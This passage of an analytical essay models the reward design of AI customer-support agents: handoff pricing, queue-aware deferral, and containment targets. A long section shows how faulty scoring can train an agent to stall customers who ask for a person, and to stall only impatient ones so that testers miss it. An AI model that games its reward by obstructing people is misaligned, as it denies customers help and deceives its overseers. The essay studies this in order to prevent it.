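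The agent's own policy also changes the cost of a handoff. Suppose the agent has ten conversations an hour, with chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 1, and all the worker's cases come from it. An agent trained with a price of $6 hands off every conversation with a chance of success below 0.75, which sends the worker 7.5 cases an hour. At that rate a handoff costs $18. The price equals the cost it produces at about $9.50, where the threshold is 0.63 and the worker gets 6.3 cases an hour. A developer who measures the handoff cost before deployment and then trains an agent on it can therefore get the wrong price even if the measurement was perfect.

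### Thresholds that depend on the queue

In *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models*, Paek and Horvitz (2004) combined predictions of failed calls with a queue model to decide when to transfer a caller. More recent theory gives the form of the best policy and some guarantees.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, consider a language model that can answer queries or send them to human experts, who are always right but may have a backlog. The *marginal cost of deferral* is the fee for the review plus the expected rise in all future costs from adding one query to the queue. The best policy is Chow's rule with this marginal cost in place of a fixed one, and they prove that its threshold falls as the backlog grows. In their main tests, a wrong answer cost 1, a review cost 0.25, and each waiting query cost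 0.03 per round. A query arrived every round, but the experts could finish one in only 35% of rounds. Without the queue, the threshold would be 0.75. With the queue, their formula gives at most 0.69, even when no queries are waiting.

The tests used simulated experts and small Qwen models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. When the experts could finish each review before the next query arrived, accounting for the queue did not help. With slower experts, the queue-aware method generally performed much better.

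Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model an AI that keeps or removes social-media posts and may also send them to a human reviewer. A wrong decision does harm in every period until a reviewer corrects it or the post's lifetime ends. They again assume that the human is always right, so the cost of a review is the harm that continues while posts wait.

They measure a policy by its *regret*, its average loss beyond that of an idealised benchmark with the same human capacity. Their proof uses a simple case in which one post arrives per period and the reviewer can handle half of them. If the AI never sends a post for review, the half that the reviewer could have checked stays uncorrected. If it sends every post, the queue grows without limit and the reviews come too late to help. In both cases the regret grows in proportion to the posts' lifetime. A fixed threshold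 does no better in the worst case, because every arriving post might fall on the side that gets no review.

Their alternative, called BACID, sends a post for review when

β × (loss that a review would avoid) ≥ number of similar posts waiting,

where β sets how much delay the company will accept to avoid a given loss. The regret of this rule grows only with the square root of the lifetime. If posts last 100 times longer, the bound on the regret rises by a factor of 10 instead of 100. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no deterministic policy of a broad class can improve on the square root.

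In the refund example, a human would avoid an average loss of $19.50 on a case where the agent has a 30% chance of success, and $6 where it has a 75% chance. With β at 0.2 per dollar, the agent would hand off the harder case if at most three similar customers were waiting, and the easier one only if at most one was. Their model doesn't include the wage, so a company would first subtract it from the avoided loss. The queue length acts as a price. In their proof, it stands in for the *dual variables* of an optimisation problem, which measure the value of one more unit of scarce capacity.

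The comparison with customer support has limits. A post awaiting review already has a provisional decision, which is often right, but a waiting customer has no answer and may leave. The guarantee also describes how regret grows for posts with long lifetimes, and a support queue may be too short-lived for that to matter much.

Both works also consider an agent that must learn its accuracy from the cases it hands off. Lykouris and Weng construct an example in which half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. A common learning method fills the review queue with text and, with high probability, never gets a video reviewed, so it keeps leaving harmful videos up. They fix this by reserving one place at the front of the queue for a post whose label would be informative. Saketos and colleagues instead have the system assume the lowest accuracy compatible with its data, so it defers more often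 while it has little data. A version that used plain averages could overestimate its accuracy after a few lucky answers, stop deferring, and never collect the evidence that would correct the estimate.

The model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for this evidence. Saketos and colleagues had one Qwen model answer each of the medical questions 20 times. When all 20 answers agreed, the shared answer was right only 79% of the time. A queue-aware method that treated agreement as a reliable measure of accuracy had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning method on those questions.

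### Limits on workload

Some companies cannot say what a minute of delay costs but know how many cases their staff can take. A limit on the total budget would not capture that capacity. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) points out that a system could stay within budget and still send every task to the same cheap, capable worker. Its method gives each worker a separate long-run limit, enforced through a queue, while learning which tasks each worker does well. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) also sets individual limits, but assigns cases using error estimates made in advance. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) studies a setting closer to customer support, in which a chatbot answers first and a human takes what it can't solve. The system has to learn how effective both are while dividing limited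 human time among several queues.

A limit on the human team's workload implies a price for a handoff, as does a minimum share of cases for the agent to answer. With a workload limit, the price is the gain from the best case left out, which may be well above the worker's wage. For example, if a team can take 30 more cases today but 50 would benefit from a handoff, a case with a gain of $4 should wait when its place could go to one with a gain of $12.

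*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) includes both kinds of cost. It charges each handoff a fixed fee for labour and adds a convex congestion cost, meaning that each further customer in the queue adds at least as much as the one before. The queue table assumes a constant waiting cost of $10 an hour. If the twentieth minute of waiting makes a customer angrier than the second, the cost at busy times is higher than the table shows.

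Workload can also reduce the quality of the human's work. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human accuracy as varying with the number of cases already handled, and keeps the workload between a lower and an upper limit. If tiredness lowers the human's success rate by the end of a shift, the threshold drops too. Earlier handoffs contribute to the later failures by tiring the worker, so they cost more than the $6 in the refund example.

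Human workers who face the same choice react differently to a fee than to a queue. *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2023) models first-line staff who can keep trying to help a customer or transfer them to an expert. A change in pay incentives at a US bank's call centre prompted the study. In its experiments, people who paid a penalty for each transfer made too few transfers, even after accounting for the penalty. When people instead received information about congestion, they showed no systematic bias. A trained language model need not share the human bias, but GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which also makes a $6 price act like a higher one.

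## Theory: how a containment target raises the price

A long queue raises the handoff price, but a containment target can raise it even when the human team is idle. If a company tells its developers to contain 60% of conversations, at most 40% can end in a handoff. When the best policy would hand off more than 40%, the developers have to set the price above a handoff's real cost, and the difference is the surcharge.

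### The target as a constraint

Let J be the average value of a conversation under some policy, after subtracting the handoff cost. Let H be the share of conversations that the policy hands off, and T the containment target. The company wants the policy with the highest J among those with

H ≤ 1 − T.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to replace the limit with a charge for exceeding it. This gives the *Lagrangian*,

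L = J − S × (H − (1 − T)),

where the multiplier S is an amount in dollars that can't be negative. For a given S, the term S × (1 − T) is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one that maximises J − S × H. A handoff adds qV − c to J and costs S on top, so it is worth

qV − (c + S).

The multiplier is therefore a surcharge S on the handoff cost c, so the handoff price is P = c + S. The deferral threshold drops from q − c/V to q − (c + S)/V. In the refund example, a surcharge of $3 lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.65.

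At the right S, either the agent uses its whole allowance of handoffs or S is zero, a condition known as *complementary slackness*. For example, if the target is 30% containment and the best policy already achieves 40%, S is zero.

*Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (Cerulli, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which a public agency must train a minimum share of the unemployed. The multiplier on the minimum works as a subsidy for each person trained, so the agency may train people who gain nothing or lose slightly. A containment target has the same effect on the conversations an agent keeps. Paying the agent $3 for each conversation it keeps is equivalent to charging it $3 for each handoff, because the two rewards differ by a constant.

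### Five kinds of request

Suppose customers bring five equally common kinds of request, and the other figures are the same as in the refund example. A handoff then gains $28.50 minus the value of the agent's own answer, before subtracting the $6 cost of the handoff.

| Agent succeeds | Handoff gains before cost | After the $6 cost | No target | 60% target | 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
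| 95% | $0 | −$6.00 | keep | keep | keep |
| 85% | $3.00 | −$3.00 | keep | keep | keep |
| 70% | $7.50 | $1.50 | hand off | keep | keep |
| 50% | $13.50 | $7.50 | hand off | hand off | keep |
| 20% | $22.50 | $16.50 | hand off | hand off | hand off |

Without a target, the best policy contains 40% of conversations and earns an average of $24.30 per conversation. To reach 60%, the agent also has to keep the requests it solves 70% of the time. That takes a handoff price between $7.50 and $13.50, which is a surcharge of $1.50 to $7.50. The company loses $1.50 on each of these extra conversations, or $0.30 per conversation overall. An 80% target takes a price between $13.50 and $22.50 and brings the total loss to $1.80 per conversation. The second step of 20 points costs five times as much as the first because the agent is much worse at the requests it now has to keep. A 100% target would need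 a price above $22.50, and if some customers insisted on a person, the agent could meet the target only by obstructing them.

The surcharge has a range because the example has only five kinds of request. Under the 60% target, allowing one more handoff would gain $1.50 and allowing one fewer would lose $7.50. Any surcharge between those amounts produces the same policy.

The 60% target may appear as a saving in a company's accounts. Wages make up $2.50 of the handoff cost, so the target cuts labour costs by $0.50 per conversation if the company can reduce its staff to match. The $0.30 loss already includes that saving, as well as the effects of shorter waits and of requests that the agent fails to resolve.

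### Deferral budgets

Research on learning to defer calls this problem a deferral or intervention budget. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) derives the best policy for a system that may defer at most a given share of cases to a human. That policy acts as if every deferral carried the same penalty. Raising the penalty never increases the deferral rate, so a developer can find the value that meets the limit with a one-dimensional search. The paper's experiments tested limits on unfairness between groups, not deferral budgets.

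When handing off and answering are equally good, the best policy sometimes has to choose between them at random. Suppose the company in the example sets a target of 70%, which allows handoffs in 30% of conversations. A surcharge just below $7.50 leads to handoffs in 40% of conversations, and one just above it leads to handoffs in 20%. The best policy uses a surcharge of exactly $7.50, which makes the two options equally good for requests the agent solves half the time, and hands off half of those requests at random.

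Charusaie and Samadi give an example of how much the wrong tie-break can increase errors. The human is always right, the classifier is right half the time, and nothing about a case shows whether the classifier will get it right. With a budget of 40%, deferring 40% of cases at random gives an error rate of 30%. But at the correct multiplier every case is a tie, so a program that breaks ties against deferral never defers and has an error rate of 50%. The example is extreme, since a support agent usually has some idea of which requests are hard.

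They also prove that finding the best policy without randomness is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance of the problem quickly. The difficulty comes from fitting groups of unequal size into a fixed allowance. This probably matters little for a busy support department, because in Cerulli's version of the problem, the best all-or-nothing assignment falls short of the best fractional one by at most the value of two cases, however many cases there are.

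### How training finds the surcharge

A developer usually doesn't know the agent's success rates well enough to calculate S. Constrained reinforcement learning adjusts it during training instead. After each round, the training program measures the handoff rate and sets

new S = max(0, S + a × (H − (1 − T))),

where a is a step size. The surcharge rises while handoffs exceed the limit and falls while they are below it, but never goes below zero. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, used this update with a reward from which they subtracted the multiplier times the penalised quantity. They changed the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so that the agent had time to respond to each new price. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) still uses essentially the same rule. The adjustable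 voucher charge in Gao and colleagues' food-delivery experiment worked in much the same way.

With a 60% target and a = $5, an agent that adapts fully between updates hands off 60% of conversations at S = $0. That is 20 points too many, so S rises to $1. The agent's behavior doesn't change at that price, and the next update raises S to $2. The agent now keeps the requests it has a 70% chance of solving, which brings the handoff rate to exactly 40%, so S stays at $2. If training had started at S = $10, S would have fallen in steps to $7 and stopped there. The two agents behave identically, so the final S is only a rough measure of what the target costs.

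*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) gives the theoretical reason for using a multiplier. The best value achievable under the limit equals the value of the Lagrangian at the best multiplier, so replacing the limit with a weighted term in the reward loses nothing in principle. This doesn't guarantee that a particular trained agent meets the target, as the tie example shows. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for service agents that decide when to intervene, advises checking the budgets separately if the theory's conditions don't hold.

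Tessler and colleagues tested the update on simulated robots, limiting the average force in their motors to 25% of the maximum. A fixed penalty of 0.1 gave 13.6% on a two-legged walker and 28.5% on a humanoid, so it was far too strict for one robot and too lenient for the other. The adaptive penalty ended between 24% and 26.7% on five of the six robots and at 15.2% on the sixth. It failed badly on one robot, the walker, which met the limit without any penalty, at 24.6%, and earned a reward of 3,364. With the adaptive penalty, the walker earned only 592. In theory the multiplier should have returned to zero and had no effect. A containment target that the best policy already meets could do similar damage if the surcharge rises early in training and the agent never recovers.

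### When requests get harder

A developer can stop adjusting the surcharge once training ends. The price then stays fixed and containment changes with the requests. Lei and Huang did something similar with their switch between two language models. They used 4,000 simulated tasks to choose a threshold that would keep the average cost below 16, then froze it. The average cost on new tasks was just under 16, but those tasks came from the same simulation. Customers' requests change when a company launches a product or alters its refund rules.

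Suppose the agent's success rate drops by 15 points on all five kinds of request, to 80, 70, 55, 35 and 5%. The best policy now contains only 20% of conversations. If the company retrains the agent to return to 60% containment, the agent must also keep the requests it solves 70% and 55% of the time. This requires a surcharge between $6 and $12, up from between $1.50 and $7.50, and the loss rises from $0.30 to $1.50 per conversation. Nobody decided to raise the surcharge, and reported containment is still 60%. The company would notice the change only if it recorded the surcharge or measured resolution.

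Requests can also get harder on average because the company has improved something else. A 60% target allows 400 handoffs out of 1,000 conversations. Suppose a better help page answers the 200 easiest requests, so those customers no longer write in. The same target now allows only 320 handoffs out of 800 conversations. The agent has to keep another 80 customers, whose requests it solves half the time, and keeping them loses $600 even though the human team is no busier than before.

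A better agent has the opposite effect. If its success rate rose to 80% on the requests that it used to solve 70% of the time, the best policy would contain 60% of requests without any surcharge.

### Hard targets, bonuses and fixed penalties

A hard target fixes containment and lets the surcharge vary, while a linear penalty adds the same surcharge to every handoff and lets containment vary. Some companies might instead pay a bonus once containment reaches a cut-off. The table compares the three schemes when success rates drop by 15 points. It assumes that the manager who receives the bonus also bears the company's losses, and it excludes the bonus from the loss.

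| Scheme | Containment before | Loss before | Containment after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard target of 60% | 60% | $0.30 | 60% | $1.50 |
| Surcharge of $3 per handoff | 60% | $0.30 | 40% | $0.30 |
| $500 bonus per 1,000 conversations at 60% | 60% | $0.30 | 20% | $0 |

The bonus works at first because reaching 60% containment costs $300 per 1,000 conversations. When requests get harder, reaching it costs $1,500, so the manager abandons the target and returns to the best policy. A manager who bore none of the losses would treat 60% as a hard target.

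A bonus also makes the surcharge depend on the date. With 20 conversations left in the month and 15 more needed to reach the cut-off, each contained conversation is worth about $33 to the manager, enough to justify keeping even requests that the agent solves 20% of the time. The surcharge is zero once containment has passed the cut-off or can no longer reach it. Because the bonus depends on a whole month of conversations, it doesn't fit easily into the reward for a single one, and is more likely to influence the people who choose the handoff price or the deferral threshold.

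The linear penalty limits the damage in the example, but somebody has to choose the $3. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that suitable penalty coefficients can be hard to find and that a fixed penalty doesn't guarantee that the system stays within its limit. That is a serious weakness if the limit is legal or physical.

### When the limit is real

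Targets are defensible because a support department's managers probably know their budget and the number of people on shift better than the dollar value of a resolved complaint. If the team can take 400 of today's 1,000 conversations, a 60% containment target matches its capacity exactly. The surcharge then reflects the real value of a slot with a worker.

But a capacity limit justifies a surcharge only while it binds, and a target set as a share of conversations doesn't track that limit. Suppose the same team can take 400 customers on any day. On a quiet day with 500 conversations, the best policy would hand off 300. The 60% target allows only 200, so 100 customers stay with the agent at a loss of $1.50 each, even though workers are free to take them. On a busy day with 2,000 conversations, the target allows 800 handoffs, twice what the team can handle.

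Averaging over a longer period makes this worse. Lykouris and Weng construct a case in which all the social-media posts arrive early and all the reviewers arrive after the posts have expired. If capacity is totaled over the whole period, the reviewers appear able to check every post, but they can check none in time. Lykouris and Weng's queue-based rule sets the price at zero when the queue is empty.

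*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* rejects a fixed penalty for deferring for a similar reason, since people work in shifts and take days off. Its system receives the workload limits after deployment and assigns cases to minimise the expected cost of errors. In tests with nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced that cost by 8.4% on average compared with the alternatives. The paper also warns against training a model to specialise in the cases it expects to keep, because the model will do badly on the others when staff are absent and it has to handle them.

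Containment is a poor measure of workload even on an average day, because it counts handoffs rather than minutes. Suppose handing off one kind of request takes four minutes of a worker's time and gains $8, while handing off another takes 20 minutes and gains $12, both before labour costs. In 20 free minutes, the worker could handle five short cases for a gain of $40, or one long case for a gain of $12. A containment target counts each case as one handoff, so it favours the long case, which gains more per handoff. A limit on minutes would put the price on the worker's time, like the multiplier on Cerulli's budget.

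A developer who derives a surcharge from a staffing limit should check whether the handoff cost already includes congestion. The $6 cost includes $2 for the delay to other customers, so adding the surcharge would charge the agent twice for much of the same congestion.

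## Theory: when blocking the way to a person pays

So far the agent alone has decided whether to hand a conversation over, but many customers ask for a person outright. A reward that penalizes handoffs also penalizes honouring these requests, and the agent avoids the penalty if the customer gives up before reaching anyone. Whether the agent gets more reward by wearing customers down than by connecting them depends on the size of the penalty, and on how the reward scores cases that a human resolves and cases that the customer abandons.

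### The agent's choice after a request

Suppose the customer with the missing refund asks for a person. The agent can hand her over at once, or it can stall, for instance by repeating the refund rules or asking her to describe the problem again. The simple model below is invented for illustration, like the figures in the refund example.

Honouring the request earns qV − P, the value of the human's expected result minus the handoff price. Stalling can end in three ways:

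- With chance s, the agent resolves the problem after all and earns V.
- With chance a, the customer abandons the conversation, for which the reward deducts L.
- Otherwise she asks again and the agent hands her over, which earns qV − P − d, where d is the extra cost of a late handoff.

The detour also costs k, mostly in the customer's time, however it ends. On average, stalling earns

sV − aL + (1 − a − s)(qV − P − d) − k.

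This is more than qV − P when

P > qV + [aL − sV + (1 − a − s)d + k] / (a + s).

The right-hand side is the critical price. Above it, stalling pays.

If the customer asks for a person again, the agent faces the same choice. As long as her chances of leaving and of getting an answer stay the same, the condition also stays the same, so an agent that gains from stalling once gains from stalling again. The policy with the highest reward is then to keep stalling until the problem is solved or the customer leaves.

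For the refund example, take s = 0.1, a = 0.4, d = $2 and k = $1, which is six minutes of the customer's time at $10 an hour. These values are guesses, though some evidence suggests that late handoffs cost more. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. When humans took over because a request was beyond the agent's abilities, customer ratings and repeat attempts were statistically indistinguishable from those in chats that humans handled throughout. When humans took over because software had detected frustration or scepticism, they were much less effective at restoring service quality. Frustrated customers may also have had harder problems, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

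### Four ways to score the same conversation

The critical price varies greatly with two scoring decisions. The first is whether the developer credits the agent when a human resolves the case after a handoff. The second is whether the developer scores an abandonment correctly as a failure (L = 0) or as a resolution (L = −$30), which happens when every contained conversation is treated as a success. The table also shows what the agent earns at a handoff price of $6, the true cost.

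| Reward | Critical price | Honouring earns | Stalling earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human resolutions credited, abandonment scores zero | $26.50 | $22.50 | $12.25 |
| Human resolutions credited, abandonment scored as a resolution | $2.50 | $22.50 | $24.25 |
| Human resolutions earn nothing, abandonment scores zero | −$2 | −$6 | −$2 |
| Human resolutions earn nothing, abandonment scored as a resolution | −$26 | −$6 | $10 |

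When both scores are right, stalling loses more than $10 per request. Stalling would pay only if a containment target added a surcharge of more than $20.50 to the $6 cost. Even the 80% target in the earlier example with five kinds of request could work with a price of $14, well below that.

If abandonment counts as a resolution, an agent earns more reward by blocking customers from reaching a person, even without a surcharge on handoffs. The critical price of $2.50 is below the true cost of a handoff, so a developer who set the price at exactly the true cost would still train an agent to stall.

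If the critical price is negative, blocking requests for a person pays even when handoffs are free. When the reward gives no credit for human resolutions, the developer would have to pay the agent more than $2 per handoff to make honouring requests the better policy, or more than $26 if abandonment also counts as a resolution. The obvious reward, which pays only for the agent's own resolutions, has this fault. Compared with a reward that credits human resolutions, it implicitly charges $28.50 per handoff, which is above the critical price of $26.50 in the table's top row.

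These figures apply when all customers are equally likely to leave. If customers differ in patience and abandonment counts as a resolution, the critical price differs between them. It rises from $2.50 to $11.50 for customers of whom only 10% leave when the agent stalls, and falls to $0.25 for those of whom 70% leave. At a price of $6, the agent therefore earns the most reward by connecting patient customers and stalling impatient ones, provided it can tell from their messages which are which. A tester who writes like a patient customer would be connected to a person and would not see the stalling.

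### Targets that no honest agent can meet

A containment target can also make obstruction unavoidable. Let u be the share of customers who insist on a person, meaning that they won't agree to another attempt by the agent. An agent that honours all their requests can contain at most 1 − u of its conversations, so an honest policy can meet the target T only if

T ≤ 1 − u.

If 30% of customers insist on a person, an 80% target fails this test. Out of 1,000 conversations, 300 customers insist, but the target allows only 200 handoffs. Even if the agent keeps all the other 700, including those it can't help, it must also keep 100 of the customers who insist. With the chances above, the agent solves the problem for about 20 of those 100, and the other 80 leave with nothing.

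Correct scoring doesn't prevent this if the training program adjusts the surcharge until the agent meets the target. Obstruction can then arise even if the developers never discussed it. Suppose the agent already keeps the other 700 customers and honours every request. Handoffs are ten points over the limit, so with the earlier step size of $5 the surcharge rises by $0.50 each round. The agent's behaviour stays the same until the surcharge passes $20.50, when stalling starts to earn a higher reward than handing off. The agent then stalls everybody who insists, handoffs fall below the limit, and the surcharge comes down again. The surcharge ends up moving back and forth around $20.50, and on average a third of the customers who insist never reach a person.

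A company can check the condition before training by counting the customers in its logs who insist on a person. But a worse agent will probably make more customers insist, which lowers the highest containment rate that agent can honestly reach.

### A fair further attempt

An agent obstructs a customer who has asked for a person when it makes her less likely to reach one, for example by asking for her order number a third time. It can offer more help without obstructing her, as long as she can still reach a person by saying she wants one. For example, it might write that it can send the refund to the new card now or connect her to a colleague in about six minutes, and ask which she prefers.

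In the model, a fair offer has a and d near zero, because the customer has little reason to leave and the handoff is hardly delayed. With both at exactly zero, the obstruction condition reduces to

s > k / (V − qV + P),

which at a price of $6 is the earlier rule for when one more attempt is worth making. If the attempt costs $1 of the customer's time, it needs a better than 13% chance of success.

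The same formula therefore covers useful persistence and obstruction, and a high reward for a further attempt doesn't reveal which of the two the agent has learned. A developer can find out by splitting up the gain. At a price of $6, with abandonment scored as a resolution, stalling earns $1.75 more than honouring the request:

- $0.75 comes from problems that the agent solves.
- $3.00 comes from customers who leave.
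- Late handoffs take away $1.00, and the detour takes away another $1.00.

Without the $3.00 from departures, stalling would lose $1.25. In this case, the agent is rewarded for losing customers, and the few problems it solves along the way don't justify the delay.

Some delay before a handoff also helps the customer. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan, in *Operational Strategies for Customer Service*, surveyed 202 people about two kinds of transfer. In a *cold transfer*, the second worker gets no context and the customer has to start again. In a *warm transfer*, the first worker introduces the customer and passes on the details. Respondents rated their satisfaction at 2.53 out of 5 for cold transfers and 3.80 for warm ones. About 72% preferred a warm transfer even when told it might mean a longer wait. An agent that asks one question to write a useful summary for the clerk is probably doing what most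 customers want, but if the clerk never sees the answer, the question just delays the customer.

### Hassle as a way to save money

Economists found a similar incentive in human call centres. In many companies, the first worker a customer reaches can offer only limited compensation, and the customer has to go to a manager for more. In *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (*Marketing Science*, 2019), Dukes and Zhu argue that this tiered organisation can raise profits because going up a level takes effort, which they call a *hassle cost*. Customers with minor complaints or false claims decide that the extra compensation isn't worth the trouble, while those with serious complaints are more likely to persist. The company pays out less because fewer people reach a worker who can offer more.

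In *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), written for general readers, Dukes and Zhu describe an Indian call centre that served a seller of language-learning products. The call centre let its first-level workers replace an item or report on an order, but not give refunds. They told callers who insisted on a refund to ring the American headquarters during business hours. Some callers wouldn't bother, so the seller kept their money. Dukes and Zhu argue that a company may gain from such hassle even when removing it would not add to operating costs.

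An automated agent that can't issue refunds and is slow to hand over would have the same effect as this first level. The main difference concerns abandonment. In the refund example, an abandonment is worth nothing to the company, and only a scoring fault makes it look valuable. In Dukes and Zhu's setting it really does save the company money. To put this in the obstruction formula, suppose that each resolution is worth $30 before a payout to the customer, so that V is $30 minus the payout. With human resolutions credited and abandonment at zero, the critical price is

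0.75V + $4.

This falls below $6 once the payout exceeds about $27.33. The agent then gains by stalling, even when the handoff is priced at its true cost and every score matches the company's accounts. To remove the incentive, the developer would have to count the customer's gain from the refund as well as the company's loss.

Hassle can also serve a legitimate purpose by screening out false claims, which complicates the argument. In a 2016 talk, *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management*, Dukes set the problem as minimising payouts while still honouring legitimate complaints, and the best organisation still had several tiers. Requiring a customer to bring in a broken laptop, an example from the 2019 article, stops people who would lie about the damage. But it also burdens honest customers, some more than others. The article cites studies and surveys suggesting that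 women, African Americans and Latinos may face higher hassle costs, in which case they would receive less compensation on average. A trained agent that stalled the customers most likely to give up could produce the same pattern without any information about who they were.

A company's need to keep its customers limits when blocking pays. The Marketing Science Institute's *Customer Frustration by Design?* warns that deliberately frustrating customers can damage a company's reputation and eventually its profits. According to the University of Minnesota, where Zhu works, companies that depend on long-term customers have reason to use less tiered structures. Such a company loses future business when a customer leaves, so L is positive. A loss of $20 would raise the critical price in the refund example from $26.50 to $42.50. Dukes and Zhu expect this restraint to be weakest where customers have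 few alternatives, as with some airlines and cable companies.

Dukes and Zhu interviewed call-centre managers and looked at incentives in more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel. But they relied on anecdotes and published reports and did not independently measure service across industries, as the Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'* notes. Their work is good evidence that hassle can be profitable, but it provides little evidence of how many companies choose it for that reason.

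### Paying the gatekeeper

A company that wants customers to reach the right person can also get the wrong referrals if it pays its front-line workers for the wrong things. Shumsky and Pinker (2003), in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (*Management Science*), study a *gatekeeper*, who makes an initial diagnosis and then either tries to solve the problem or refers the customer to a specialist. The gatekeeper is less likely to solve more complex problems. They derive the best referral rate, then consider how a company should pay a gatekeeper whose decisions it can't fully check. A bonus tied only to the referral rate doesn't always produce the best result, so the company may also need to pay for the number of customers served.

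A referral rate is a weak basis for pay because it doesn't show which customers the gatekeeper refers. Suppose an automated agent meets a 60% containment target by handing off 400 of 1,000 customers. If it stalls 100 who need a person and hands off 100 easy cases instead, its referral rate is still 40%.

Hathaway and colleagues, who built on this work, give figures from the bank that prompted their study. The bank changed its staff scorecard in April 2018, partly to encourage fast transfers of long problems and discourage transfers of short ones. The scores affected bonuses and shift assignments. For calls about access to online banking, the median worker's transfer rate fell from 13.6% in the six months before the change to 8.9% in the six months after. Other changes at the bank may have contributed, and the lower rate could mean either fewer wasteful transfers or more customers stuck with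 the wrong person.

Their experiment also shows how a human gatekeeper's limited time can make up for a badly designed reward. In one version, participants earned 100 points for each request they solved and nothing for a transfer. The first attempt took 10 units of time and succeeded in half of cases. The second took 30 more units and always succeeded. A participant who transferred after every failed first attempt earned an average of 50 points in 10 units, or 5 per unit. One who always continued earned 100 points in an average of 25 units, or 4 per unit. Transferring was the better policy, even though the transfer itself earned nothing, because it left time for the next customer.

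An automated agent that can hold any number of conversations at once loses nothing by continuing one. It would earn 100 points per customer if it always continued and 50 if it transferred after the first failure, so it would learn never to transfer under the same reward. A bonus for customer volume wouldn't help if the agent can already talk to everyone who writes in. A limited shift gives a human worker a reason to transfer customers, so developers who copy a human pay scheme into a reward need to give the agent another reason.

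Hathaway and colleagues also estimated how much people overreact to a transfer charge. When the financial return to transferring was the same, the charge lowered the transfer rate by 14.4 percentage points. The experiment measured only whether participants continued or transferred, and its simulated customers could not give up. Customers in a real support chat can give up, so an agent that avoids a transfer charge may be losing customers instead of solving their problems.

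### Changing the scores

Crediting human resolutions raises the critical price by qV, or $28.50 in the refund example. If the reward has both scoring faults, this correction alone raises the critical price from −$26 to $2.50, still below the $6 cost. Scoring abandonment at zero, without the other correction, raises it by $24, to −$2. The agent will therefore still stall if the developer corrects only one fault. Correcting both raises the critical price to $26.50.

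A developer could also charge for abandonment by setting L above zero. Each extra dollar raises the critical price by a/(a + s), or 80 cents here. If the developer can't observe human workers' results and gives no credit for their resolutions, a $10 charge raises the critical price to $6, just enough to remove the gain from stalling. An effect this large depends on customers leaving often. If 10% left and the agent solved 30% of the problems, each dollar would add only 25 cents.

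A company can score an abandonment only if it recognises it. A customer who closes the chat window may have her answer or may have given up. Suppose the reward credits human resolutions, but the company's records count some abandonments as resolutions. The critical price is then $26.50 minus $24 times the share of abandonments miscounted. Honouring requests earns a higher reward than blocking them only if the company catches more than 15% of abandonments at a handoff price of $6, or 46% at $13.50, the lowest price that could produce 80% containment in the example with five kinds of request. The company can therefore tolerate many errors in its records if the surcharge is low, but a higher containment target requires better records of who gave up.

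*Optimising Call Centre Operations using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows one way to set the penalty for losing a caller. It describes a program trained to route callers to staff, with a reward that discourages waiting, idle staff and lost callers. The penalty for an abandonment or a full queue is 125 points, based on an average wait of about 126 seconds under random routing. This ties the penalty to a measured quantity, but the average wait is a poor guide to what a caller loses by giving up. If the program also lost one point for each second of waiting, it would score higher when a caller hung up immediately than when a caller waited three minutes and got help.

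Pricing the customer's time also makes stalling less attractive. Each extra dollar in k raises the critical price by $2, because stalling prevents a handoff only half the time but the detour always takes the customer's time. If the reward credits human resolutions but scores abandonment as a resolution, raising k from $1 to $2.75 removes the gain from stalling at the $6 price. This values the customer's time at $27.50 an hour instead of $10. If the reward also fails to credit human resolutions, k would have to be $17 for a six-minute detour.

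If a time penalty stops growing when the customer leaves, an agent that drives her away in two minutes also gets a smaller penalty than one that helps her in ten. The developer should therefore correct the score for abandonment before relying on the penalty.

### Making the request binding

These remedies all depend on estimates of V, q and the customers' behaviour. A company can avoid needing most of these estimates by making an explicit request for a person binding. A program outside the language model detects the request and starts the handoff, whatever the handoff price. If the same program runs during training, the agent can't stall after a request the program detects, so training can't reinforce stalling in those cases. Where the law gives customers a right to speak to a person, the company has to do something like this anyway.

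The company should leave binding requests out of the containment target too. In the example where 300 of 1,000 customers insist on a person, an 80% target would then apply to the other 700, so the agent would have to keep 560. An honest agent can meet that target, although it may still have to keep cases that it should hand off.

The program also has to check that the customer gets connected. The handoff check in *SCOPE* would be a useful starting point, because a reply that only apologises or asks another question fails it. But it covers only the agent's final reply, so an agent that stalled for six messages and then transferred the customer would pass. After a binding request, the check should apply to the agent's next reply.

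The agent can still get around the rule in two ways. The program may miss requests that customers phrase indirectly, such as "is anybody there?", and the obstruction formula still applies to those. The agent can also gain reward when customers leave before they ask, for example by never mentioning that human workers are available. A binding rule therefore works best with a reward that also scores abandonment correctly. The rule also can't make up for missing staff. If the company connects customers to a queue that nobody answers, they still can't reach a person, but the obstruction is now outside the agent's control.

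### Requests made by reflex

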